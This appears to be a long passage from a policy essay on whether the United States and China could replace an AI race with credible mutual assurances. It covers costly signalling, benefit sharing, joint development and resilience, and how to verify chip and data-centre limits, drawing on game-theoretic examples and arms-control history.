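Many officials could fear a rival's AI without saying so in speeches, because governments choose their public reasons to suit an audience. A Russian diplomat who feared American AI would gain little by admitting it in Geneva, since the admission would make Russia look weak. Saying that existing law is enough would sound more confident and invite less argument.

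Talk about China is weak evidence that an American refusal comes from fear of conquest, because it is also a popular way to defend many other American policies, including some that companies want for commercial reasons. Suppose an observer thinks fear of conquest and commercial ambition are equally likely to explain a refusal. If a fearful government would talk about keeping the lead 90 percent of the time and an ambitious one 70 percent, hearing such talk should raise the observer's estimate of fear only from 50 to about 56 percent.

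Officials within one government can also disagree. The Los Angeles Times describes Trump's team as divided over how far to regulate AI, with Bessent favouring modest voluntary guardrails. So a refusal may be a compromise between officials who fear China, others who doubt the danger and others who dislike regulation, and no single motive would explain it.

Historians could begin to work out why Stalin refused the Baruch Plan only after they gained access to Soviet records, and they still disagree. The equivalent papers on AI are secret. Until they become public, we could learn more from an offer that required a government to give something up than from another speech. If the United States proposed a slowdown that took effect only when China accepted the same terms, a Chinese refusal would show that American fear wasn't the only obstacle. If China accepted and the United States then withdrew,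 it would be hard to believe that the United States had been racing only because it was afraid.

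## Which mutual assurances could remove the reason to race

An offer reassures a rival only if a government planning conquest would lose too much by making it. A speech is less convincing because such a government could give the same one. Kydd (2000) built a theory of reassurance on this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

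### How large a first step has to be

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory. Two players play two rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate. A benign player has the preferences of the Stag Hunt, and a hostile player has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player knows their own type but not the other's.

In the second meeting, benign players earned $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting the other player. For hostile players these two amounts were reversed. Both types earned 33 cents if neither player cooperated, and nothing if they cooperated and the other player didn't. The first meeting had the same payoffs multiplied by α, so a larger α made it riskier to cooperate in that meeting.

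Let *t* be the chance that the other player is benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up 33α cents in the first meeting for a chance *t* of gaining an extra 67 cents in the second, so pretending loses money on average when α is above 2*t*. If *t* is below one half, a benign player will risk cooperating first only if α is below 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is one-third, the first meeting must matter at least two-thirds as much as the second, and at most twice as much. If *t* is 10 percent, the range is 20 to 25 percent as much. Very suspicious states can still find a first step that works, but it must be smaller, and they have little room for error in choosing its size.

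The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear launch decisions probably proved little, since a government planning conquest could have made it just as easily. The same is true of the vaguer understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Halting all large training runs would prove far more, but a frightened government might not dare to go first. A step in between, such as stopping one large project for a fixed period, would be closer to what Kydd had in mind.

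The experiment had 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates. Middle-sized first steps worked best, as Kydd predicted, but less well than his model implied. Even when players had a two-thirds chance of meeting someone benign, pairs of benign players cooperated at most 54 percent of the time. When the chance was one-third, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with middle-sized steps. Many players earned less than they could have because they were too pessimistic. In one high-trust version, cooperating first was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for refusing.

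How students play a game for a dollar is weak evidence of what presidents would do. Presidents have better advice but also much more to lose.

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

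### What the two sides could offer

Proposals for AI assurances act on different parts of the claim.

| Assurance | What it would change | Who gives what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to overthrow the other government | What each side expects the other to do with a lead | Both give up regime change and subversion | Now, though the promise matters most once one side is far ahead |
| Limits on the most threatening uses | Whether a lead would allow conquest | Both give up tools for disarming a nuclear rival; the leader gives up more | Before anyone deploys them |
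| Guaranteed share for the loser | What a state gains by racing | The winner gives the loser wealth, technology or computing power | Both agree before anyone has won; the winner pays afterwards |
| Joint development | Whether either side can get ahead alone | Both contribute researchers, chips and some control | Before either side has a large lead |
| Resilience | What the loser stands to lose | Each state pays to protect itself | Before a rival's AI becomes dangerous |

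### Promises to leave the other government alone

The simplest assurance is a mutual promise not to use AI to overthrow the other side's political system. President Franklin Roosevelt and the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, exchanged letters containing a similar promise in November 1933, when the United States recognised the Soviet Union. Each country agreed not to interfere in the other's internal affairs or shelter groups that wanted to overthrow its government. Less than two years later, American communists attended a congress in Moscow of the Communist International, which directed communist parties abroad. Washington protested, and Moscow denied that it was responsible for the organisation.

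An AI propaganda campaign would be even easier to deny. The two sides would also disagree about what they had promised, because Beijing might regard an uncensored Chinese-language chatbot as subversion even if the American company offering it saw it as a product.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken made a promise of this kind in May 2022, when he said that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system. That October, Washington introduced sweeping chip controls, and the following March Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Blinken's promise did not require the United States to give anything up, so it was much weaker evidence of American intentions than the controls were.

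### What happened to Libya and Ukraine

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Neither country gave him a formal security guarantee, but the deal implied that he could stay in power if he disarmed. Libya handed over its most sensitive nuclear equipment within months, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said the deal was a trick to make Libya easier to attack.

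Libya was far from having a working bomb, so keeping its nuclear programme might not have saved Gaddafi. The leaders who bombed Libya had not made the deal themselves, and they faced a crisis that nobody had foreseen in 2003. This makes the case more worrying for a state considering a promise about AI, because such a deal could fail even if everyone who negotiated it was sincere.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept the launch codes. In Budapest in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. The United States insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because it did not want to commit itself to fighting. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

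Other parts of the Ukrainian bargain went much better. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped pay for dismantling missiles. These exchanges happened in stages, so either side could stop if the other did not deliver. The promise about borders, by contrast, had to last for decades after Ukraine had given up its main source of leverage.

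Some such promises hold. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles and kept them out. The CIA continued to support sabotage and assassination plots for several years, but the United States did not invade during the rest of the Cold War. It also had little to gain from an invasion that could have restarted a crisis with Moscow, whereas a state with a decisive lead in AI would be much more tempted to use it.

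### Limits on the most threatening uses

The two governments could give up particular tools of conquest rather than promise good intentions. They might agree not to use AI to disable each other's nuclear command systems, and not to build networks that track all of the other's missile submarines. The state with better AI would give up more. That would make its offer more believable, because a state planning to disarm its rival would need these tools.

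In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites against missiles, a limit later reduced to one. Each left most of its own cities exposed, so the other could still retaliate. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Either side could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice. A national missile defence would have taken much longer than that to build, so the other side would have had years to respond. In AI, six months is about as long as the recent gap between American and Chinese models, and a state that left an agreement might deploy a new hacking tool on the day its notice expired.

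Secrecy is another problem, because a government could write software for attacking command systems without anyone outside noticing, while radars and interceptors are large and visible. The government could also truthfully say that it was studying such attacks to defend itself.

Karl Mueller's chapter in Perry World House's collection mentions a more radical assurance, in which the United States would deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack so that China could punish it for misusing a lead. Mueller points out that this would reassure China only if China believed it could do enough damage, and that American AI facilities are numerous, partly redundant and mostly privately owned. The companies that own them would have to agree to stay vulnerable, and it is hard to imagine their shareholders or Congress accepting this.

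### A guaranteed share for the loser

A government has less reason to race if it will receive part of the prize even when its rival wins. The invented example from earlier can show how large that part would have to be. In its first version, each state got 60 if both held back and 35 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 81 and the other got 9. Each state therefore did better by racing, whatever the other did.

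Now suppose the winner must give the loser a share worth *g*. A lone racer wins without catastrophe 81 percent of the time, and the rival that holds back does so 9 percent. The racer therefore expects to give 0.81*g* and receive 0.09*g*, which leaves it with 81 − 0.72*g* and its rival with 9 + 0.72*g*. A two-way race is still worth 35, because each state is equally likely to give the share or receive it.

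| Share for the loser | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 9 | 35 | No level of confidence is enough |
| 30 | 59.4 | 30.6 | 35 | 88 percent |
| 35 | 55.8 | 34.2 | 35 | 16 percent |
| 40 | 52.2 | 37.8 | 35 | It holds back regardless |

A share of 30 is barely enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Raising it to 35 greatly reduces how much each government must trust the other to hold back. At 40, each government does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs that trust.

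Each state would still have to trust the winner to hand over the promised share. If both put the chance of that at 73 percent, a promised share of 40 is worth about 29, which is just enough to create an assurance game, where each state does best to hold back if the other does. The chance must be about 90 percent for holding back to be best whatever the rival does.

Even those figures are too optimistic if payment depends only on the winner's honesty. A government that secretly planned to keep everything would still expect at least 81 from racing alone, however much it trusted its rival. Removing the temptation to race therefore requires a way to force the winner to pay.

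The leader could deliver part of the share early by letting the laggard own stakes in the leader's AI companies, or by selling it enough chips to run advanced systems on its own territory. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Here, the laggard would need some way to stop the leader from taking the rewards back after winning the race.

Nuclear weapons might help enforce a sharing agreement, because a nuclear-armed state that lost the race could defend factories and data centres on its own soil. But if the winner had a decisive advantage, it could still take back the chips. A sharing agreement is therefore hardest to enforce in the situation the claim describes, where the winner can impose its will on everyone.

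The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a share. Military power is much harder to divide than tax revenue. A Chinese government that received 40 percent of the income from American superintelligence might still feel unsafe if the United States controlled the system that produced it.

### Why the bargain has to come early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that power-sharing agreements are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. A state may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the future to a 20 percent chance of all of it. But both sides have this reason to sign only while neither knows who will win.

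The first part of the argument depends on what a government wants. Suppose the first gains matter most to it, because they bring security and prosperity, and it values a share of the prize at the square root of that share. A fifth of the prize is then worth about 45 percent as much as the whole, while a one-in-five chance of the whole is worth only 20 percent as much. But to a government that cares mainly about being ahead of everyone else, a fifth of the prize might be worth almost nothing.

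The room for a deal would shrink gradually as one state became more likely to win. With the same square-root values, two evenly matched states would each accept any share above 25 percent, which leaves plenty of room. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 64 percent, leaving its rival no more than 36 percent. With a 95 percent chance, it will demand at least about 90 percent, and a state certain to win has no selfish reason to share.

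American officials already believe they are ahead, so they may see little reason to insure against losing. China, which is behind, should find a guaranteed share more attractive but would have less to offer in return.

The military balance may still be more uncertain than rankings of AI models suggest. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that governments can't reliably predict what military capabilities their rivals will develop, or how a war would go if both sides had adaptive AI. It recommends preparing plans for cooperation now, even if nobody will accept them yet, so they are ready when the old consensus breaks down. That seems sensible, because a frightening incident could change leaders' minds faster than diplomats could draft an agreement.

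### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan offered to share with the Soviet Union a technology that might have upset the nuclear balance. In 1983 he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and use the defence to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived.

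Reagan repeated the offer to Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take it seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or milking machines. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the system to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement, though the two leaders had come close to promising enormous cuts in nuclear weapons.

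Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology, even if Reagan was sincere. The Soviet Union would have had to accept limits on its missiles first and then wait for a technology that did not yet exist. Reagan would have left office by the time it was ready, and a later president or Congress could have refused to share it. The United States also gave up nothing by making the offer in 1986, since it had no working system to share.

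An American offer to share the benefits of superintelligence while restricting chip sales would have the same weakness. Beijing could doubt that a country that won't sell it the best chips today would give it something far more valuable after winning the race. Selling some of those chips now would make the offer more believable, but it would also help China race.

Gorbachev later signed an arms agreement without receiving the technology. In February 1987 he stopped demanding limits on missile defence as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear weapons.

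Some historians give part of the credit to Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov and Yevgeny Velikhov, who argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat the American system. On this account, Gorbachev no longer needed Reagan's promise. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine put more weight on trust. They argue that Gorbachev's view of the United States changed, partly under the influence of his closest advisers, and that accepting inspections was an act of trust because it left his country vulnerable.

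Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different priorities for AI. If the countermeasures mattered most, China would be more likely to accept limits once it was confident it could survive an American lead. Repeated meetings and gestures that require sacrifice could do more if trust was the main factor.

### Developing AI together

If the United States and China built the most powerful AI in a shared project, neither would have to wait for the other to hand over a share. Each would contribute researchers, chips and money from the start, and neither could use the system without the other's consent.

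In the invented example, a careful joint project with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and an equal split would be worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 to each state. That is more than the 35 from a two-way race but less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But a partner could learn everything it needed and then leave. If it could then race alone, its expected payoff would be 81.

A joint project therefore needs to ensure that a government would lose a lot by leaving. On the International Space Station, the American side has provided most of the electricity and the Russian side has provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. The partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because neither side could easily run the station alone. An AI project could divide its chips or its control systems in a similar way, but software is much easier to copy than space station hardware.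 Either government might also keep a secret national project running.

Joint work on safety alone would be less risky. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. He revealed little that could help an attacker. But AI safety methods might be harder to separate from methods for making AI more useful. Modest improvements in safety can also make racing look more attractive.

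Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing somewhat, if Beijing thought that America's partners would restrain it. The coalition of democracies in Amodei's essays would have the opposite effect if its members had joined to pressure China.

### Making second place survivable

The assurances discussed so far depend on what a rival will do. A state can also make itself harder to subjugate, so it has less need to trust anyone.

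In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND combines this idea with promises of restraint. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to work together on dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new capabilities, so that others would not expect it to subjugate them. It would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare all of society for AI attacks and accidents by protecting AI facilities, strengthening cybersecurity and planning how to keep essential services running.

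Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He proposes them as a base for further steps, and relies on resilience to protect each side if the other breaks its promises.

In his programme, a promise not to attack AI projects mainly protects the leader, whose project is the more obvious target, while a promise not to use AI to subjugate others protects the laggard. If both sides kept only the first promise, the laggard would have given up sabotage without becoming any safer from the winner.

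His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one state overwhelming power. This is plausible, because new weapons and medicines need testing and manufacture as well as ideas. But a government that expects a sudden breakthrough will not find the plan very reassuring. When the United States invests to avoid falling behind, China may also see this as an attempt to pull ahead.

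Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan that depends less on China's cooperation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND released that April, calls for protecting the American AI industry and preparing defences against AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The plan also aims to leave American leaders with as many options as possible once advanced AI exists.

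Whether resilience reduces the reason to race depends on how much the winner loses when the loser becomes safer. Suppose that, in the invented example, resilience raises the value of defeat from 0 to 40, but the winner still gets 100. A state then gets 84.6 if it races alone, 41.4 if only its rival races and 49 if both race. Losing would be less bad for either state, but racing would still be the better choice whatever the rival did.

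The result changes if the winner's prize is largely power over the loser. If resilience stops the winner from taking 40, it has the same effect as a guaranteed share of 40, and holding back becomes the best choice. Resilience is also much better than a promised share because the loser doesn't have to wait for the winner to hand it over.

Resilience would remove the reason to race only if both states had it. If only the United States became resilient, it would have less to fear from a Chinese victory and China would have less to gain from one, but China would still have as much to fear from an American victory, and the United States would have as much to gain. American leaders might then race with more confidence. The Rideout strategy could therefore make the United States safer without giving China a reason to stop racing.

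*Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, an unsigned blog review of the strategy, raises two objections. Beijing might see American efforts to protect data centres as preparation for a confrontation. And if an AI lead compounds because AI keeps improving itself, surviving the transition might only delay defeat. The second objection is more serious, though it holds only if the leader can turn research into weapons faster than the laggard can build countermeasures.

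The first objection depends on which measures the United States chooses. Mueller argues in his earlier chapter that most ways of protecting AI facilities add little offensive power, so they need not alarm a rival much. Missile defences or tools for attacking enemy networks would be more alarming. A government that wants its resilience to reassure others could start with backup power, better software security and medical stockpiles.

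Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. That argument may help win support for resilience in Washington, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the United States wants resilience so that it can race for longer.

### Whether assurances invite exploitation

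Critics of reassurance argue that a hostile state will accept an assurance, behave well while little is at stake and cheat when the prize is large enough. Yoder and Haynes associate this view with offensive realism, the theory that states can almost never be sure of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Restraint is also dangerous for a benign state, so the critics doubt that any signal can be both safe enough to send and enough of a sacrifice to be believed.

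Kydd replies that benign and hostile states lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only hostile states gain from exploiting others. Hostile states therefore always have an extra reason not to cooperate, so there should be some first step that a benign state would take and a hostile one would not. The experiment partly supports this argument. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first step was smallest and nearly 85 percent when it was largest. Even with the largest step, hostile players made about one in seven of the cooperative moves.

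AI strengthens the critics' argument because the final prize could be so large. A hostile government that expects to end up ruling the world may keep dozens of minor agreements first. Using the experiment's payoffs, with a one-third chance that the rival is benign and a final stage worth 100, a hostile state would refuse the first step only if it put at least about 67 at stake, far more than any hotline or joint statement does.

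*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends building trust through a series of agreements in which each side can test the other's good faith at limited risk. It also warns that distrust can make leaders dismiss genuine offers, so a policy of never being fooled has risks too. But small tests reveal little about what a state will do when the stakes are much higher, so later agreements would have to test more.

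Governments can also choose assurances that they can take back. The United States could license the export of a limited number of chips to China each month and stop if China broke the agreement, but it could never recover the weights of its best model once it had handed them over. Ukraine's experience shows that the same caution applies when a state is asked to destroy something it can't quickly rebuild.

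The best protection against exploitation is to reduce what an exploiter can win. In the invented example, a state without a secure share gets 9 if it holds back while its rival cheats, compared with 35 if both race. With a secure share of 40, holding back while the rival cheats gets it 37.8, slightly more than if it had also raced. A suspicious government would therefore be wise to secure its share, or build its resilience, before agreeing to slow down.

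## Whether assurances can be checked without exposing secrets

A government that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rival is slowing down too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states can usually check this, but that inspection may leave the inspected state too vulnerable. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see what an attacker would need to know.

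### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating, which people often blame for the failure of arms control, is an incomplete explanation because a state can always let inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would notice cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. The watched state can stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. A deal deters cheating when

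δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitors detect a secret programme in a given period, and λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished, k is the cost of the programme, S is the total value the deal saves for the two sides, and δ is how much the two sides care about the future. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The formula gives a minimum level of monitoring, which rises if the watched state could arm quickly or if the new weapon would greatly change the balance of power.

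There is also a maximum level of inspection that the watched state can safely allow. If inspectors learn too much about its defences, their own government may do better by attacking, or by building arms to exploit what they found, than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum. Suppose inspectors need a 60 percent chance of catching a secret programme. The two sides can make a deal if the watched state can safely allow inspections that give them a 70 percent chance, but not if it can safely allow only a 40 percent chance. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

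If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible in this model, even over a weapon that would quickly and decisively shift the balance of power. With perfect monitoring, each state would learn at once that its rival had started to arm, and could respond as fast as it could have without a deal. Fear of a decisive weapon makes closer inspection necessary, but it prevents agreement only when closer inspection is unsafe. This assumes that a state that expects to win the arms race will accept compensation for staying out of it.

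### The evidence from earlier arms control

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him personally. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Saddam's resistance to inspections as a sign that he still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

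Saddam's case is close to the autocratic version of the claim, because his fear of being overthrown by a democracy stopped him from proving that he had disarmed. In the same case, a democracy misused an inspection system.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily count the ones under construction. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain's navy feared that inspections would expose how low its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

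The INF Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging case. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled for closer checks at fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds about the risk of inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

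Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. This doesn't show that the trade-off caused 40 percent of arming, because governments had other reasons to arm and Coe and Vaynman chose which negotiations to examine. But the same trade-off appears in both dictatorships and democracies, and with weapons as different as bombers and germs.

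### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this theory to AI in their chapter of Perry World House's collection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI look almost the same and both are becoming part of nearly everything else. Software that plans deliveries can also coordinate drones, and an army could retrain a civilian system in hours. An inspector might need a model's algorithms, training data and the plans for using it to find out what it was for, which would reveal commercial and military secrets.

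They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who could examine its best AI models might learn about both its economy and its armed forces.

One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, or run them on special chips and separate networks. The cartel would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules.

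In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe list the conditions for the plan to work. A state that cheats must be unable to keep a secret advantage for long, the advantage must be limited, and being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its adversaries. The plan therefore works only if the claim's first link is false. Marking military systems would also do little to enforce a slowdown, since an unmarked civilian model could be just as capable.

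If an agreement limited the size of all AI projects, inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a model was civilian or military. The thousands of chips needed to train a leading model are also harder to hide than software, because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of electricity. But inspections would still risk exposing secrets, because the buildings that inspectors most needed to enter would contain some of the country's most valuable ones.

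### How much checking is enough

In the first version of the invented example, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state, an even race 35 and racing alone 81. Let *d* be the chance that monitors catch a secret race early enough for the other state to restore an even race. Cheating is then worth

81(1 − *d*) + 35*d* = 81 − 46*d*

This is less than 60 when *d* is above about 46 percent, so monitors could miss half of all violations and still deter them.

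Monitoring also protects the state that keeps its word. If its rival cheats, that state's payoff is 9 without monitoring and 9 + 26*d* with it, where *d* is the chance of detection. At a detection chance of 46 percent, the payoff is only about 21, compared with 35 from an even race. A government that thought its rival might misjudge the odds and cheat anyway would therefore want much better detection than the minimum.

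These figures are for cheating that monitors detect early. If they detect it late, the other state starts racing from behind. The risk of catastrophe is then 30 percent, as in any two-way race, but the cheating state has a better than even chance of winning.

| Cheat's chance of winning once caught | What cheating is worth if caught | Detection chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 35 | 46 percent |
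| 60 percent | 42 | 54 percent |
| 70 percent | 49 | 66 percent |
| 80 percent | 56 | 84 percent |
| 86 percent or more | 60 or more | No chance is high enough |

Suppose monitors have a 10 percent chance of noticing a secret project each month. Over six months they have about a 47 percent chance, but by then the project's head start might have made the race uneven. To have about the same chance of catching it within two months, they would need about a 27 percent chance each month. In an intelligence explosion, even two months would be too long.

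False alarms also raise the detection chance needed, because they make holding back less rewarding. If an honest state has a 10 percent chance of facing a false accusation that restarts the race, holding back is worth 57.5 instead of 60, and the detection chance must be above 51 percent.

### What monitors can check today

The most detailed survey of methods is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) that had not gone through formal peer review. They divide the monitors' work into checking that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and checking that nobody has large undeclared ones.

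A cheater will choose the violation that monitors are least likely to detect. If monitors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the system's chance of detecting cheating is about 30 percent, which is too low for the invented example. A second, independent method that also finds 30 percent of hidden data centres would raise the chance of detecting one to 51 percent. This is why Baker and colleagues want several layers of checks that don't share the same weaknesses.

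Monitors would start counting advanced chips at the factory, recording who owned each batch and where it was, then keep checking random samples until the owners destroyed the chips. No treaty has yet tried this. Dodge and Hochberg point out how badly existing export controls work, citing a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A count that the buyer's government had agreed to would be easier to run than a ban the buyer wanted to avoid, but monitors would still have to account for millions of chips already sold.

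Satellites can help find large data centres by photographing construction, cooling equipment and power lines. They can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods.

Power meters inside a data centre could give monitors reason to suspect undeclared work if the chips used much more electricity than the declared work required. Ordinary meters already exist, but researchers still need a reliable way to calculate how much power a given AI job should use.

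Chips with the right security features could also sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, so that the chips' owner can't easily alter the record later. Nvidia, Huawei and other companies have built or announced some of these features, and a limited version of the signed record already exists. But security researchers keep finding flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the technology. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

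Monitors might instead attach separate devices to existing chips. These would sample the data passing between chips, and a computer that both sides trusted would compare the samples with the declared work. The computer could also repeat random parts of a training run to check the declared results. Both methods are still mostly designs. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

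Nuclear inspectors have carried out on-site inspections for decades, escorted by the country they are inspecting. AI inspectors could count chips and examine seals in the same way, without reading any models. Governments could also interview staff, use their own spies and offer whistleblowers a safe way to report violations. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how often they would work. Whistleblowers would face much greater risk in a country that punishes disclosure than in one with a free press.

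The best evidence that monitors can examine AI without seeing its secrets is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes how the participants inspected the testing code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each could see the result without seeing the others' data. The demonstration shows that the method works between organisations that want it to succeed, but making it work between hostile states is much harder.

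Harack thinks confidential computing hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined American or Chinese attack. For those secrets, he proposes that a state's computers create a mathematical fingerprint of each computation as it happens. The state would later bring its data to a neutral data centre guarded by both sides. A program there would check that the data matched the fingerprints and that the work had followed the rules, and only its answer would leave the building.

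Nobody has built this system for a treaty. Harack expects a complete set of verification tools to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the longer study behind his article, assumes difficult technical and political conditions, so its support for verification doesn't depend on governments being unusually cooperative.

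Even a perfect verification system would only check the rule that governments had written. If they limited the computing power used to train a model, better algorithms would let developers do more within the limit each year. Baker and colleagues therefore think verification could only delay others from acquiring new capabilities, giving governments time to understand them and prepare defences.

### Whether autocracies would cheat while democracies comply

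Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on an AI agreement while American courts enforce it, and they doubt that verification could solve this problem. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary and cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose journal published their article, adds that the United States tends to keep following an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

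Versailles is better evidence for the institute's complaint about weak responses than for failed detection. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to respond. Coe and Vaynman found that France, which had every reason to be strict, admitted that inspections had worked while they lasted. In the invented example, *d* should include only cheating that the other side detects and responds to. If American monitors detected 80 percent of Chinese violations but Washington acted on only half of those, *d* would be 40 percent, and China would still do better by cheating.

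Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on being able to track chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, because a few countries control the supply. Those same countries could help monitors count chips under a treaty, and smuggling would weaken both the policy and the treaty. Their best reply is that denial needs no Chinese cooperation and can slow China even if some chips get through.

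The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their argument better than Versailles does. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union nonetheless secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

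The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

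An autocracy can therefore run a huge illegal programme for many years while its main democratic rival largely keeps its word. The case also suggests that relying on whistleblowers is risky. There was one major defection in the 17 years after the signing, or about 6 percent a year, though a single case can't establish a reliable rate. In the invented example, monitors need a 46 percent chance of catching a cheat before the cheat gets far ahead.

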